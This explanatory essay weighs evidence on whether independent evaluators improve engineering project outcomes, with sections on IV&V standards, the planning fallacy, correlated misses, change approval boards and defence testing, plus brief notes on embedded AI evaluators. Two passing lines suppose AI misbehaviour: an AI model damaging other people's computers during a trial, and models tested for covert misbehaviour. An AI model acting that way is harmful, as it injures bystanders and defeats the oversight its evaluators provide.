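# Do independent safety evaluators improve project outcomes? Evidence from engineering and its limits for AI

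## What counts as an independent evaluator and as a project outcome

An independent evaluator is a person or body that assesses a project without belonging to the team that builds it. Examples include an engineer hired by a transport ministry to check a railway's cost estimate, a navy laboratory that tests software written by another laboratory, and a research group that probes an AI model before its release. Governments and companies pay for this work in the hope that their projects will stay closer to budget and schedule and harm fewer people. Specialists still disagree about whether evaluators cause these improvements.

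The effect of independent evaluators on project outcomes is hard to measure. Easterbrook (1996), who worked at NASA's software-checking facility, reported in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes* that there was no generally accepted method for judging how well a particular checking contract had worked. People also use the word "independent" for quite different arrangements. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". But evaluators told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that no standards govern how they work with the companies they assess.

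There are three competing views on whether separating the evaluator from the builder (the team or company that designs and makes the product) improves results. The first is that separation helps, because outsiders notice faults the builder has stopped seeing and gain nothing from an early finish. The second is that it does more harm than good, because outsiders know less about the work and their findings come late. The third is that separation matters little in itself, and that results depend on who appoints the evaluator, who pays and who can suppress the findings.

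### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineering has detailed definitions of independent evaluation. IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE, covers verification and validation, the checks that show whether software meets its specification and whether it serves its purpose. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) says verification ensures that "you built it right" and validation ensures that "you built the right thing". When a separate organisation does the checking, engineers call it independent verification and validation, or IV&V. An annex to the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2005) divides that independence into three kinds. IEEE (2025) has since issued a revision that also covers hardware and whole systems, but NASA's 2022 standard still defines IV&V by the same three kinds of independence.

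Technical independence requires that the checkers must not have worked on the software. They should form their own understanding of the problem and of how the proposed system solves it, and they should use their own test tools. If a second version of a tool would cost too much, as with a large simulator, they may share the builder's, but they must first test it for errors that could hide errors in the product.

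Managerial independence means that an organisation outside both the development team and programme management is responsible for the checking. The checkers choose which parts to examine, which techniques to use, what schedule to follow, and which problems to pursue. They deliver their findings to the development team and programme management at the same time, without first asking for the development team's approval.

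Financial independence means that someone other than the builder controls the checkers' budget. IEEE's reason is that a development team running late will be tempted to spend the testing money on fixing its own problems, which leaves the checkers unable to finish.

An evaluator can have one of these kinds of independence without the others. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a study of the Space Shuttle's software from the early 1990s, describes a safety office at the Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director. This made the office independent of the Shuttle programme's chain of command, but it still depended on the programme for part of the money for its checking work.

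IEEE's definition of financial independence is also rather narrow, since it covers only control of the budget while the job lasts. An evaluator with a protected budget can still hope for next year's contract or sell the same client something else. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, sets wider conditions. It asks that evaluators not be owned or governed by the AI companies they evaluate, have no other significant business with them and receive no reward that depends on the findings. These conditions would still allow a flat fee from the company.

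### Five common arrangements

IEEE grades each kind of independence as rigorous, conditional or minimal. Five recurring arrangements in engineering and AI rank roughly as follows on a similar scale.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's review | Weak | Minimal | Minimal |
| An internal safety team with its own reporting line | Partial | Partial | Weak, unless its budget is separate too |
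| A contractor whom the builder pays | Strong | Depends on the contract | Disputed |
| An embedded evaluator | Partial | Depends on the terms | Depends on who pays |
| A government inspector | Strong, given its own experts | Strong | Strong |

A colleague who reviews a design before it proceeds is somewhat independent because they did not write it. But they have the same manager and deadline as the designer, and share most of the designer's assumptions.

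An internal safety team is separate from the developers but belongs to the same organization. On the Shuttle, for example, IBM's developers and internal checkers reported to different parts of the company. Internal checkers have the advantage of knowing the system, but IEEE rates their work as only conditionally independent in technical, managerial and financial terms. They tend to share the assumptions and tools that hid an error from the developers, feel pressure from their peers, and depend on a budget the developers control.

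Authorities disagree about whether a separate budget is enough to make an evaluator independent when the company under scrutiny funds it. Large programmes often have a lead company, the prime integrator, that manages development and also hires the firm that checks it. IEEE counts such a firm as financially independent if the integrator sets aside a separate budget for it. The National Academies study examined much the same arrangement and cited the common source of direction and money as one reason independence was incomplete. The same disagreement recurs in almost every later dispute over evaluators' pay.

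"Embedded" has two nearly opposite meanings. In IEEE's scheme, embedded checkers are the builder's own staff and rank lowest on every measure of independence. In AI, an embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes Anthropic describing the evaluator's access as "comparable to an employee's". This arrangement is closer to IEEE's integrated form, in which an organisation with its own management and money works alongside the developers and gives up some technical independence for speed. The source of the money varies, though, even within one company. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for this work, while METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was discussing a role on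 its own funds.

A government inspector answers to the state and draws a public salary, so the builder doesn't control the inspector's orders or budget. But expertise may be scarce outside the industry. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked for the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that people who know enough will probably have encountered those they assess. The state is also sometimes the builder. The US Navy had one of its laboratories write software for its Trident submarines and another check it, which separates the two teams well but leaves both inside the Navy.

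### The powers to see, advise, publish and stop

Independence describes an evaluator's relationship to a project and does not determine what the evaluator can do, so even a fully independent body may be able to do very little.

In practice, an evaluator needs access first, because its other powers depend on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that a company's account of its own AI system draws on inside access but lacks credibility, while outsiders may have no conflict of interest but too little access to judge the risk. The law can require more access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes draft European rules under which the European Commission could inspect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the computers that host it, and whatever the company's own employees can reach. Evaluators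 who work inside a company may still lack such access. One researcher told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors could read the company's internal messages.

An evaluator advises by telling the builder, or the builder's client, what is wrong and what to do about it. How much weight the advice carries depends on what the recipient must do next. NASA's 2022 standard requires its software assurance staff to confirm that the project manager responds to each issue they raise and tracks it until it is closed, but it doesn't require the manager to agree with them.

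When evaluators can publish their findings, people outside the project, such as customers, insurers, legislators and the press, can act on them. IEEE's definition does not include the power to publish, because under it, findings go to the developers and the programme's managers. In AI, this power has become disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

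To stop is to prevent a launch, a release or the next stage of work. NASA distinguishes degrees of this power. To "approve" a document is to sign it as ready for release, which usually one person does. Several others may have to "concur", which means recording that they find the proposed course acceptable. For instance, a project manager approves the software development plan while the safety organisation concurs. Where the rules require its concurrence, the safety organisation can do more than advise, because withholding concurrence holds up official acceptance, but it does not control the plan.

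These powers probably affect results in different ways. An evaluator who can only advise can improve a project only if somebody else acts on the advice. An evaluator who can stop the project may prevent an accident by doing so, but will also make the project late. Apollo Research tests AI models for covert misbehaviour. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

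### Cost, schedule and safety failure

A cost overrun is the actual cost minus the estimated cost, divided by the estimated cost. If a sponsor estimates a tunnel at $100 million and it costs $130 million, the overrun is 30 per cent. If an outside reviewer had persuaded the sponsor to raise the estimate to $125 million before approval, and the tunnel still cost $130 million, the overrun would have been 4 per cent, but the sponsor would have spent just as much. A smaller overrun therefore doesn't show that the reviewer made the tunnel cheaper, though the more accurate budget would still have been useful and might have led the sponsor to choose a different project. The actual cost should also include the evaluator's fee, which Easterbrook put at typically a few per cent of development cost for independent verification and validation (IV&V).

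A schedule overrun is measured the same way, but in time instead of money. A project planned for 40 months that takes 50 has overrun by 25 per cent. The result depends on which plan one measures from, because managers often reset the target date after a slip. A project measured against its last plan can appear to be on time despite years of delay.

A safety failure is harm, or a breach of a safety limit, that a product or its development or testing causes. Development and testing count because they can cause harm before any customer uses the product. For example, a rocket engine can explode on the test stand, and an AI model can damage other people's computers during a trial. A breach counts even if it causes no harm. A hazard, which NASA defines as a state or set of conditions with the potential to cause harm, is not yet a failure.

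Failures also vary widely in severity. IEEE grades the consequences of software errors on four levels, from negligible (minor injury or a slight loss of performance) to catastrophic (a death, the loss of the whole mission, or extensive financial or social loss). Because the scale combines injuries with financial and mission losses, a count based on it can include failures that hurt no one. Most projects have no catastrophic failures, with or without an evaluator, so a change in their frequency is very hard to detect.

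Improving one of the three outcomes can worsen another. Easterbrook notes that the developer's job is to deliver on time and within budget while the checker's is to find errors and risks, and that these goals conflict whenever fixing a problem takes time or money. A review that raises cost by 5 per cent and averts a fatal accident does badly on cost but very well on safety.

### Outputs, outcomes and effects

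Much of what evaluators record about their work is output, such as faults found, reports written and recommendations accepted. These are easy to count but hard to interpret. According to IEEE's annex on measurement, finding few faults per page of design may mean that the developers did good work, that the checkers did poor work, or some of both.

The standard also defines V&V effectiveness as the number of faults the checkers found divided by the number found by all sources. If the checkers found 60 of 80 known faults, the figure is 75 per cent. The measure leaves out faults that nobody found, so if another 40 remain because developers and checkers tend to overlook the same things, the checkers caught only half. It also doesn't show how many of the 60 would have been missed without the checkers, since the developers might have found most of them a month later.

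A low count of findings can also mislead. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the mere presence of a capable IV&V team gives developers a strong incentive to work carefully. If so, a good evaluator may improve the project's outcome yet find few problems, because the developers expected to be checked and took more care.

The effect of an evaluator is the difference between what happened with the evaluator and what would have happened to the same project without one:

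effect = outcome with the evaluator − outcome without the evaluator

If a bridge went 20 per cent over budget with a review and would have gone 35 per cent over without one, the review reduced the overrun by 15 percentage points, even though the bridge still went over budget. Researchers can observe only the first figure. They have to estimate the second from similar projects, and they usually estimate an average effect across many projects because a single case can't show what the review changed.

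The comparison case also needs defining, because a project without an outside evaluator may still have internal evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes internal teams as carrying out the main risk assessments and outsiders as confirming and supplementing them. The effect of an outside evaluator at such a company is therefore what it adds to the internal team's work, which could be much smaller than the effect of having any evaluation at all.

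Comparing reviewed with unreviewed projects mixes the evaluator's effect with differences that existed before the review, because clients tend to send evaluators to unusual projects. NASA's *SWE-141*, a handbook entry tied to an earlier edition of the agency's software rules, required IV&V for human space flight, for projects costing more than $1 billion over their life and for those with significant radioactive material. Such projects would probably differ from the rest in overruns and accidents even without a review.

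## The case for separating evaluators from builders

People who favour separation argue that a builder's position distorts judgement, even when the builder is careful and honest. Builders forecast from their own plans, gain from a favourable verdict, and overlook mistakes that follow from their own assumptions. An evaluator outside the team may at least partly avoid these problems.

### Optimism about one's own plans

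The planning fallacy, described by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In their account, planners usually take an "inside view" and estimate the project step by step, which leaves out the strikes, illnesses and design changes that nobody can list in advance. Taking an "outside view" means setting the plan aside and looking at the average and range of outcomes for similar projects.

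In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. About a year into the work, he asked each member to write down how many more months a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but hadn't used it. The team carried on and finished some eight years later. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), in which Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story, traces over-optimistic forecasts to treating each project as unique.

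Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared people's forecasts of their own work with forecasts by observers. They first confirmed that people underestimate how long their own work will take by telephoning 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis. Those who finished while the researchers were keeping records had expected to take 33.9 days on average, but took 55.5. Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

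For the comparison, 41 students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. The researchers matched each student with three observers, 123 in all, who predicted when that student would finish. Every observer knew the student's deadline and prediction. Some also read the student's plans, some read how long earlier assignments had taken the student, and some read both.

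On average the students forecast 5.5 days, the observers forecast 8.5, and the work took 6.8. The observers avoided the students' optimism but were no more accurate. Their forecasts were off by an average of 2.7 days and the students' by 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The direction of the error can still matter to a client, who may lose more from a late project than an early one. Only 29 per cent of the students finished by their own date, while about two-thirds finished by the observers' dates.

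Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record when they explained their forecasts, compared with 2 per cent of the students. But even the observers who had seen only the student's plans forecast 8.0 days, so their caution didn't come only from knowing the record. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the students were working out how to finish, while the observers were judging whether to believe a forecast, which led them to think about what might go wrong.

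A companion experiment weakens the case for bringing in an outsider by showing that people can correct their own optimism with the right prompting. The researchers asked some students to recall how earlier assignments had gone and work out how that experience might apply to the new one. These students' forecasts were too optimistic by only 0.1 days on average, and 60 per cent finished by the date they had forecast. The prompting had no effect on the work itself, since these students finished no sooner than the others.

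A better forecast can still change a project's outcome if it arrives before the decision to go ahead. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who studies large projects, describes such a case in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2012). He reviewed the passenger forecast for a multibillion-dollar railway, which he calls the A-Train, on behalf of an investor whom the sponsors had asked to bear part of the risk of low demand.

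The A-Train's sponsors forecast 14.1 million passengers in the first year and estimated a 5 per cent chance that the number would fall short by 15 per cent or more. Flyvbjerg compared the forecast with 61 completed rail projects. Their passenger numbers had averaged 41 per cent below forecast, and 80 per cent of the projects had fallen short by at least 15 per cent. With an average shortfall, the A-Train would carry about 8.3 million passengers. The sponsors' forecaster objected that the A-Train was unique. Flyvbjerg replied that physically different projects can still be statistically similar, because rail projects of many kinds tend to miss their forecasts in the same direction.

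The investor pulled out. Because Flyvbjerg disguised the project, nobody else can check which figure was closer to the truth, but the review clearly affected a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He acknowledges that his method may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any on record, and that suitable comparisons are harder to find when a technology is new.

### A stake in the verdict

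Builders who are honestly too optimistic should welcome correction, but some know their forecasts are too favourable. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, argues that Kahneman and Lovallo pay too little attention to the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get projects started.

Flyvbjerg's main example is urban rail. Cities compete for scarce national funds by promising low costs and many passengers. A city that submitted an honest forecast while its rivals exaggerated would probably lose the money, so no city has a reason to be the first to stop exaggerating. Teaching forecasters about the outside view won't help much, because they aren't trying to be accurate. Flyvbjerg therefore wants banks, national auditors or independent analysts to check promoters' forecasts, and governments to withhold money from projects whose promised benefits turn out to be inflated.

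It is hard to tell how much of the error is deliberate. In Flyvbjerg's data, five privately funded railways attracted an average of 30 per cent of their forecast passengers, compared with 62 per cent for 56 public ones. He takes this as a sign that promoters inflate forecasts to attract investors. But five projects is a small sample, and the A-Train's forecaster produced the forecasts for two of them. In *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) found smaller overruns on Norwegian roads after outside review began, and they note that decisive proof of dishonesty has been hard to find.

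The argument from incentives applies even when managers are honest. Suppose a company finds a fault shortly before release. The fault has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm, and fixing it would cost $1 million. The expected harm is $2 million, so the fix is worth making. But if the company would bear only $30 million of the damage, with customers and bystanders bearing the rest, its own expected loss is $600,000. A manager who calculates honestly on the company's behalf will release the product without the fix. Replacing the manager with a more careful person wouldn't solve this, because the problem comes from the manager's position.

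An evaluator who isn't responsible for the schedule doesn't share the builders' incentive to release on time. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 followed this reasoning when it recommended a technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. But an evaluator who loses nothing from a delay may give too little weight to the harm it causes.

Evaluators can also acquire a stake in what they find. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks AI companies to shield embedded evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and asks for funding arrangements that would continue after unflattering findings. These requests imply that working for a different organisation is not enough to free an evaluator from pressure.

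### Fresh eyes

Even an honest builder with realistic expectations and no deadline will miss some faults. A programmer who has misread a requirement will probably misread it again when checking the code. An evaluator reading the requirement for the first time may read it correctly. IEEE requires evaluators to form their own understanding of the problem for this reason.

How much an evaluator adds depends on which faults they miss as well as how many. Suppose the builder misses 20 per cent of faults and the evaluator misses 40 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, even this rather poor evaluator will catch 60 per cent of the faults the builder missed, and 8 per cent of all faults (0.2 × 0.4) will get past both.

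Misses are often related, however. Let B equal 1 if the builder misses a given fault and 0 if not, and let E do the same for the evaluator. Let p be the builder's miss rate and q the evaluator's. B × E equals 1 only when both miss, so the chance that both miss is the average of B × E. By the definition of covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together, that average is

P(both miss) = pq + cov(B, E)

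The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is √(p(1 − p)). This gives

P(both miss) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, the standard deviations are 0.40 and about 0.49, and their product is 0.196. The chance that both miss is therefore 0.08 + 0.196r.

| Correlation (r) | Faults that both miss | Share of the builder's misses that the evaluator catches |
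|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 11% |
| 0.61 | 20% | None |

The share of faults that both the builder and the evaluator miss can't exceed 20 per cent, because the builder misses only 20 per cent. With these miss rates, that limits r to about 0.61. At that limit, the evaluator misses every fault the builder missed, so the review catches no additional faults.

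The formula also shows how an outsider who knows less can be more useful than an expert insider. Suppose a colleague of the builder misses only 25 per cent of faults, but the colleague's misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the builder's. Together they miss about 14 per cent. The builder and the outsider who misses 40 per cent would together miss fewer, as long as the correlation between their misses is below about 0.29. This is perhaps the strongest reply to the complaint that outsiders don't know the product well enough, but it only works if outsiders' misses are less correlated with the builder's than a colleague's are.

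The builder's and evaluator's misses are probably not always independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. Suppose that 80 per cent of faults are easy to find, and that the builder misses 10 per cent of these and the evaluator 30 per cent. Of the remaining hard faults, the builder misses 60 per cent and the evaluator 80 per cent. Overall, the builder misses 20 per cent of faults and the evaluator 40 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same fault 8 per cent of the time. But even if the two never meet and their misses are unrelated within each group, both will miss 12 per cent of all faults, which corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.2 between their misses.

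### Separate programmers who made the same mistakes

Software engineers tested this problem directly because they hoped to build safer systems through N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system accepts the majority answer. Engineers calculated the benefit by assuming that separately written programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

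Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program that decides from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. An earlier experiment had already exposed ambiguities in the specification. The students had instructions not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Nine programs came from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another program that had already survived several million tests.

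Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The paper's test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs, a tenth as many.

Programs from different universities also shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Given their failure rates, chance alone would probably have produced no overlap. Anyone using the Irvine program to check the Virginia program would have compared each wrong answer with another wrong answer. This pair's overlap reached the ceiling in the formula, even though different people had written the two programs on opposite sides of the country.

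About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when numerical precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

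The experiment was limited to one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and most of the programmers were students with less than a year of outside experience. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for software that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment could establish that separate versions fail independently.

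The experiment is also limited as evidence about evaluation, because the programmers were all solving the same problem and none was inspecting another's work. An evaluator checking a program may look for the borderline cases that its author forgot. Even so, the experiment shows that organisational separation does not guarantee statistical independence. The students had different teachers and no contact across the two universities, but their programs still failed together about ten times as often as expected by chance.

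Supporters of separation can accept this and ask that evaluators differ from builders in more than their employer. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways backup systems could fail together and then change the designs, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different. An evaluator could similarly choose tests that target the builder's likely blind spots. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them say where their conclusions differ. Several evaluators who trained in the same field and use the same tests would help much less.

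### Predictions that set this view apart

If reviewed projects turned out better than similar unreviewed ones, that would be evidence against the view that separation sacrifices too much knowledge and takes too much time. But it wouldn't show whether the improvement came from the evaluator's separation or from the terms on which the evaluator was appointed and paid. The argument from incentives doesn't settle this either, because people who stress appointment and pay also rely on it. The arguments about builders' optimism and evaluators' fresh eyes are more useful here, because they apply even when the builder pays the evaluator.

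Suppose a company moves its evaluators out of the team that builds the product but still appoints them, pays them and controls what they publish. If separation itself helps, overruns and safety failures should fall. People who think independence depends mainly on who appoints and pays the evaluators would expect little change. People who worry that evaluators outside the team will know too little about the project would expect worse results.

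Among evaluators who work on identical contracts, those whose training and methods differ most from the builder's should prevent more failures, even when they know the product less well. If knowledge of the product matters most, evaluators whose training and methods are closest to the builder's should prevent more.

An evaluator who stays with one builder for years will tend to adopt the builder's assumptions, so the benefit of an outside perspective should shrink even if the evaluator's pay and terms of appointment never change. Those who think the main drawback of separation is that evaluators know less about the project would expect the same evaluator to become more useful each year.

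## The case against separation: lost knowledge, delay and divided responsibility

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese managers in 1950, later condensed his advice into 14 points. In the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, the third begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." By the time an inspector finds a bad part, the factory has already paid to make it and must pay again to repair or scrap it. The factory will also keep making bad parts until somebody changes the process. Deming wanted managers to build quality into the product from the start. For a large project, this suggests that a client gains more by helping builders avoid faults than by paying outsiders to find them afterwards.

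Deming criticized mass inspection, but factories never stopped checking their products. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, notes that carmakers still test every engine. A factory can also learn what goes wrong by studying thousands of copies of the same part, but engineers can't do this with a tunnel they will build only once. Critics of separation can therefore accept the need for checking while arguing that people who know the product should do it early, and that handing it to outsiders loses information, takes time and leaves everyone feeling less responsible for the result.

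### What outsiders don't know and aren't told

Outsiders start with less knowledge of the product than the people who built it. They can make up for this by noticing different faults, but only up to a point. In the earlier example, a builder missed 20 per cent of faults, and a check by a colleague with similar blind spots cut the share missed to about 14 per cent. An outsider whose misses were unrelated to the builder's would have to catch about 32 per cent of all faults to match that colleague. A good test laboratory could probably do this, but a reviewer with two weeks to understand a system that took five years to build might not be able to.

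Builders could tell outsiders what they know, but they may have reasons not to. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, analysed this problem for company boards, which both advise and monitor chief executives. A chief executive who tells the board about a problem gets better advice, but also helps the board monitor more closely. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so the executive has more to lose by talking to it, and keeps quiet if that loss would outweigh the benefit of the advice. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

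A simplified version with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose advice about a problem is worth 10 to the chief executive. A board that knows about the problem will overrule the executive with probability m, which costs the executive 40. A board that doesn't know does nothing. The executive speaks up only if

10 > 40m

which means that m must be below 25 per cent. A friendly board that would overrule the executive one time in five hears about the problem, while a strict board that would do so half the time doesn't. Suppose the advice is also worth 10 to shareholders and each overruling is worth 30. The friendly board is then worth 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 to them. The strict board would have been worth 25 if it had known about the problem, but it is worth nothing because nobody told it.

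The same reasoning applies to a builder and an evaluator, but it depends on the builder controlling the information. Suppose the evaluator has a chance d of discovering the problem without help. Silence then costs the builder 40md on average, while speaking up costs 40m − 10, so the builder speaks up if

10 > 40m(1 − d)

The builder will speak up to the strict evaluator, who overrules half the time, once d exceeds 50 per cent. A client whose builders won't confide in a strict evaluator could therefore give that evaluator access to records and staff instead of choosing a friendlier one.

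The theory is hard to test on real boards. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach point out that a board's membership and a company's conduct influence each other. If companies with independent boards did worse, the boards might have caused the poor results, or shareholders might have appointed independent directors in response to them.

### Checkers who rely on one another

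After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the plants less secure. One danger was common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, a new guard might secretly be working with the attackers. Another was social shirking, in which each guard makes less effort because others are on duty. A third was overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks.

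Shirking and overcompensation could easily occur in engineering. A programmer may skip rechecking the code because a separate team will test it. That team may assume the programmer has already run the basic tests. Their manager may accept a tighter schedule because two groups are checking the work. If a fault gets through, each group can reasonably say the other should have caught it.

The builder would have to relax a fair amount before having an evaluator did more harm than good. Suppose again that the builder normally misses 20 per cent of faults and the evaluator misses 40 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, 8 per cent of faults get past both. If the builder relaxes and misses 30 per cent, this rises to 12 per cent, which is still better than the 20 per cent missed without an evaluator. The builder would have to miss 50 per cent to cancel the evaluator's benefit. If the correlation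 between their misses is 0.3, however, missing about 33 per cent is enough.

There is little direct evidence of how much checkers relax. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as its managers added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect is possible under its assumptions, but not how often it occurs. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that larger guard forces can backfire, but replied that Sagan's arguments only prove that planners need to think carefully about how many guards to use. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The US Air Force's view is that a capable checking team makes developers more careful, which would be the opposite of shirking.

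### Waiting for approval

Handing work to an outsider takes time even if the outsider finds nothing wrong. A review that needs two days of effort will take 12 days if the evaluator sends five rounds of questions and the builder takes two days to answer each round. Delays can also lead builders to release changes in larger batches. If an approval board meets once a month, developers may save up 20 changes and release them together, and if the release fails, they have to work out which of the 20 caused the failure.

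Software companies often have such a board, called a change advisory board, which decides whether a team may release its changes. Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018), in *Accelerate*, examined whether approval by a board or a manager outside the team was associated with better results. According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, they used data from the 2014 to 2017 State of DevOps reports, which were based on annual surveys of people who work in software. They judged results by how long a change took to go from writing to release, how often teams released, how long teams took to restore service after a failure, and what share of releases failed.

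Teams that needed outside approval were slower on the first three measures, and outside approval was not correlated with failure rate. Forsgren, Humble and Kim concluded that it was worse than having no approval process. They recommended review by a colleague on the same team, along with automated tests that reject bad changes. DORA, the research programme behind the surveys, still gives similar advice. Its *Streamlining change approval* says that outside approval harms delivery performance, and that teams perform better when they clearly understand the approval process.

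Later accounts from industry mostly agree. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* describes a study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which found that frequent releases were associated with successful changes and that change advisory boards were largely ineffective as a control. This is striking because a regulator has little reason to dislike controls. In IT Revolution's *DevOps and CAB* (2023), staff of the restaurant chain Wendy's said their releases became faster and better after they streamlined approval. But the streamlining was part of a wider overhaul of the company's technology, which could also explain the improvement.

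Surveys that compare different companies at a single point in time can't show that outside approval caused the slowness. Suppose half of companies run old systems that take 30 days to change and half run new systems that take five, whether or not a board approves the work. If 80 per cent of the companies with old systems have a board and only 20 per cent of those with new systems do, companies with boards will take 25 days on average and the others 10. The boards would appear to add 15 days even though they had no effect. This pattern is plausible because banks and other regulated companies often have both old systems and strict approval rules.

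Causation can also run the other way. Octopus Deploy, which sells release management software, says companies sometimes set up boards after a series of failed releases. If a board then brought a company's failure rate down to the average, a survey would show no correlation even though the board had worked.

Outside approval may also have a benefit that doesn't show up in the failure rate, because the rate counts releases, which can contain very different amounts of work. Suppose a team without a board releases one change at a time, a team with a board releases 20 at a time, and 2 per cent of each team's releases fail. If changes fail independently, each change from the team with a board is about 20 times less likely to fail. Nobody knows whether the surveyed companies differed this much, but the finding that outside approval went with less frequent releases makes the problem plausible.

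These boards also do much less than the evaluators in most of this debate. Team Topologies describes teams submitting documents and attending meetings to get permission, which is different from having an outsider test the product. The surveys therefore give some reason to doubt late sign-off by people who know little about the work, but they are weaker evidence about independent testing. NASA's test of separate verification teams is more direct evidence on that question.

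### Why weapons programmes run late

American weapons programmes offer a better test of the complaint about delay, because some programme officials have long said that independent testers delay their work. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. The office belongs to the Pentagon but is separate from the parts of the military services that buy and test weapons. It approves plans for operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions, and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress before full-scale production begins.

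J. Michael Gilmore, who became director of DOT&E in 2009, twice had the office examine why programmes ran late. *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* (Gilmore, 2011) covered 67 programmes, and *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2014 Update* (DOT&E, 2014) extended the work to 115. Both reviews distinguished problems in running a test, such as an unavailable ship or target, from faults in the weapon that a test exposed. Most programmes had more than one cause of delay.

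| | 2011 review | 2014 review |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes examined | 67 | 115 |
| Tests exposed faults in the weapon | 56 (84%) | 87 (76%) |
| Trouble in running a test | 8 (12%) | 26 (23%) |
| Trouble in running a test was the only cause | 1 | 0 |

In 2014 the office also counted funding, scheduling or management problems in 72 programmes, and manufacturing, software or integration problems in 61. Trouble in running tests affected 16 of the Navy's 43 programmes, often because testers had to wait for ships or targets, but only 10 of the 72 programmes outside the Navy. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* concluded that fixing faults, rather than testing, delays programmes. Operational tests were also cheap. In Gilmore's article, they averaged 0.65 per cent of a programme's cost across 78 programmes, although he acknowledged that they can take up a large part of the budget in the years they take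 place.

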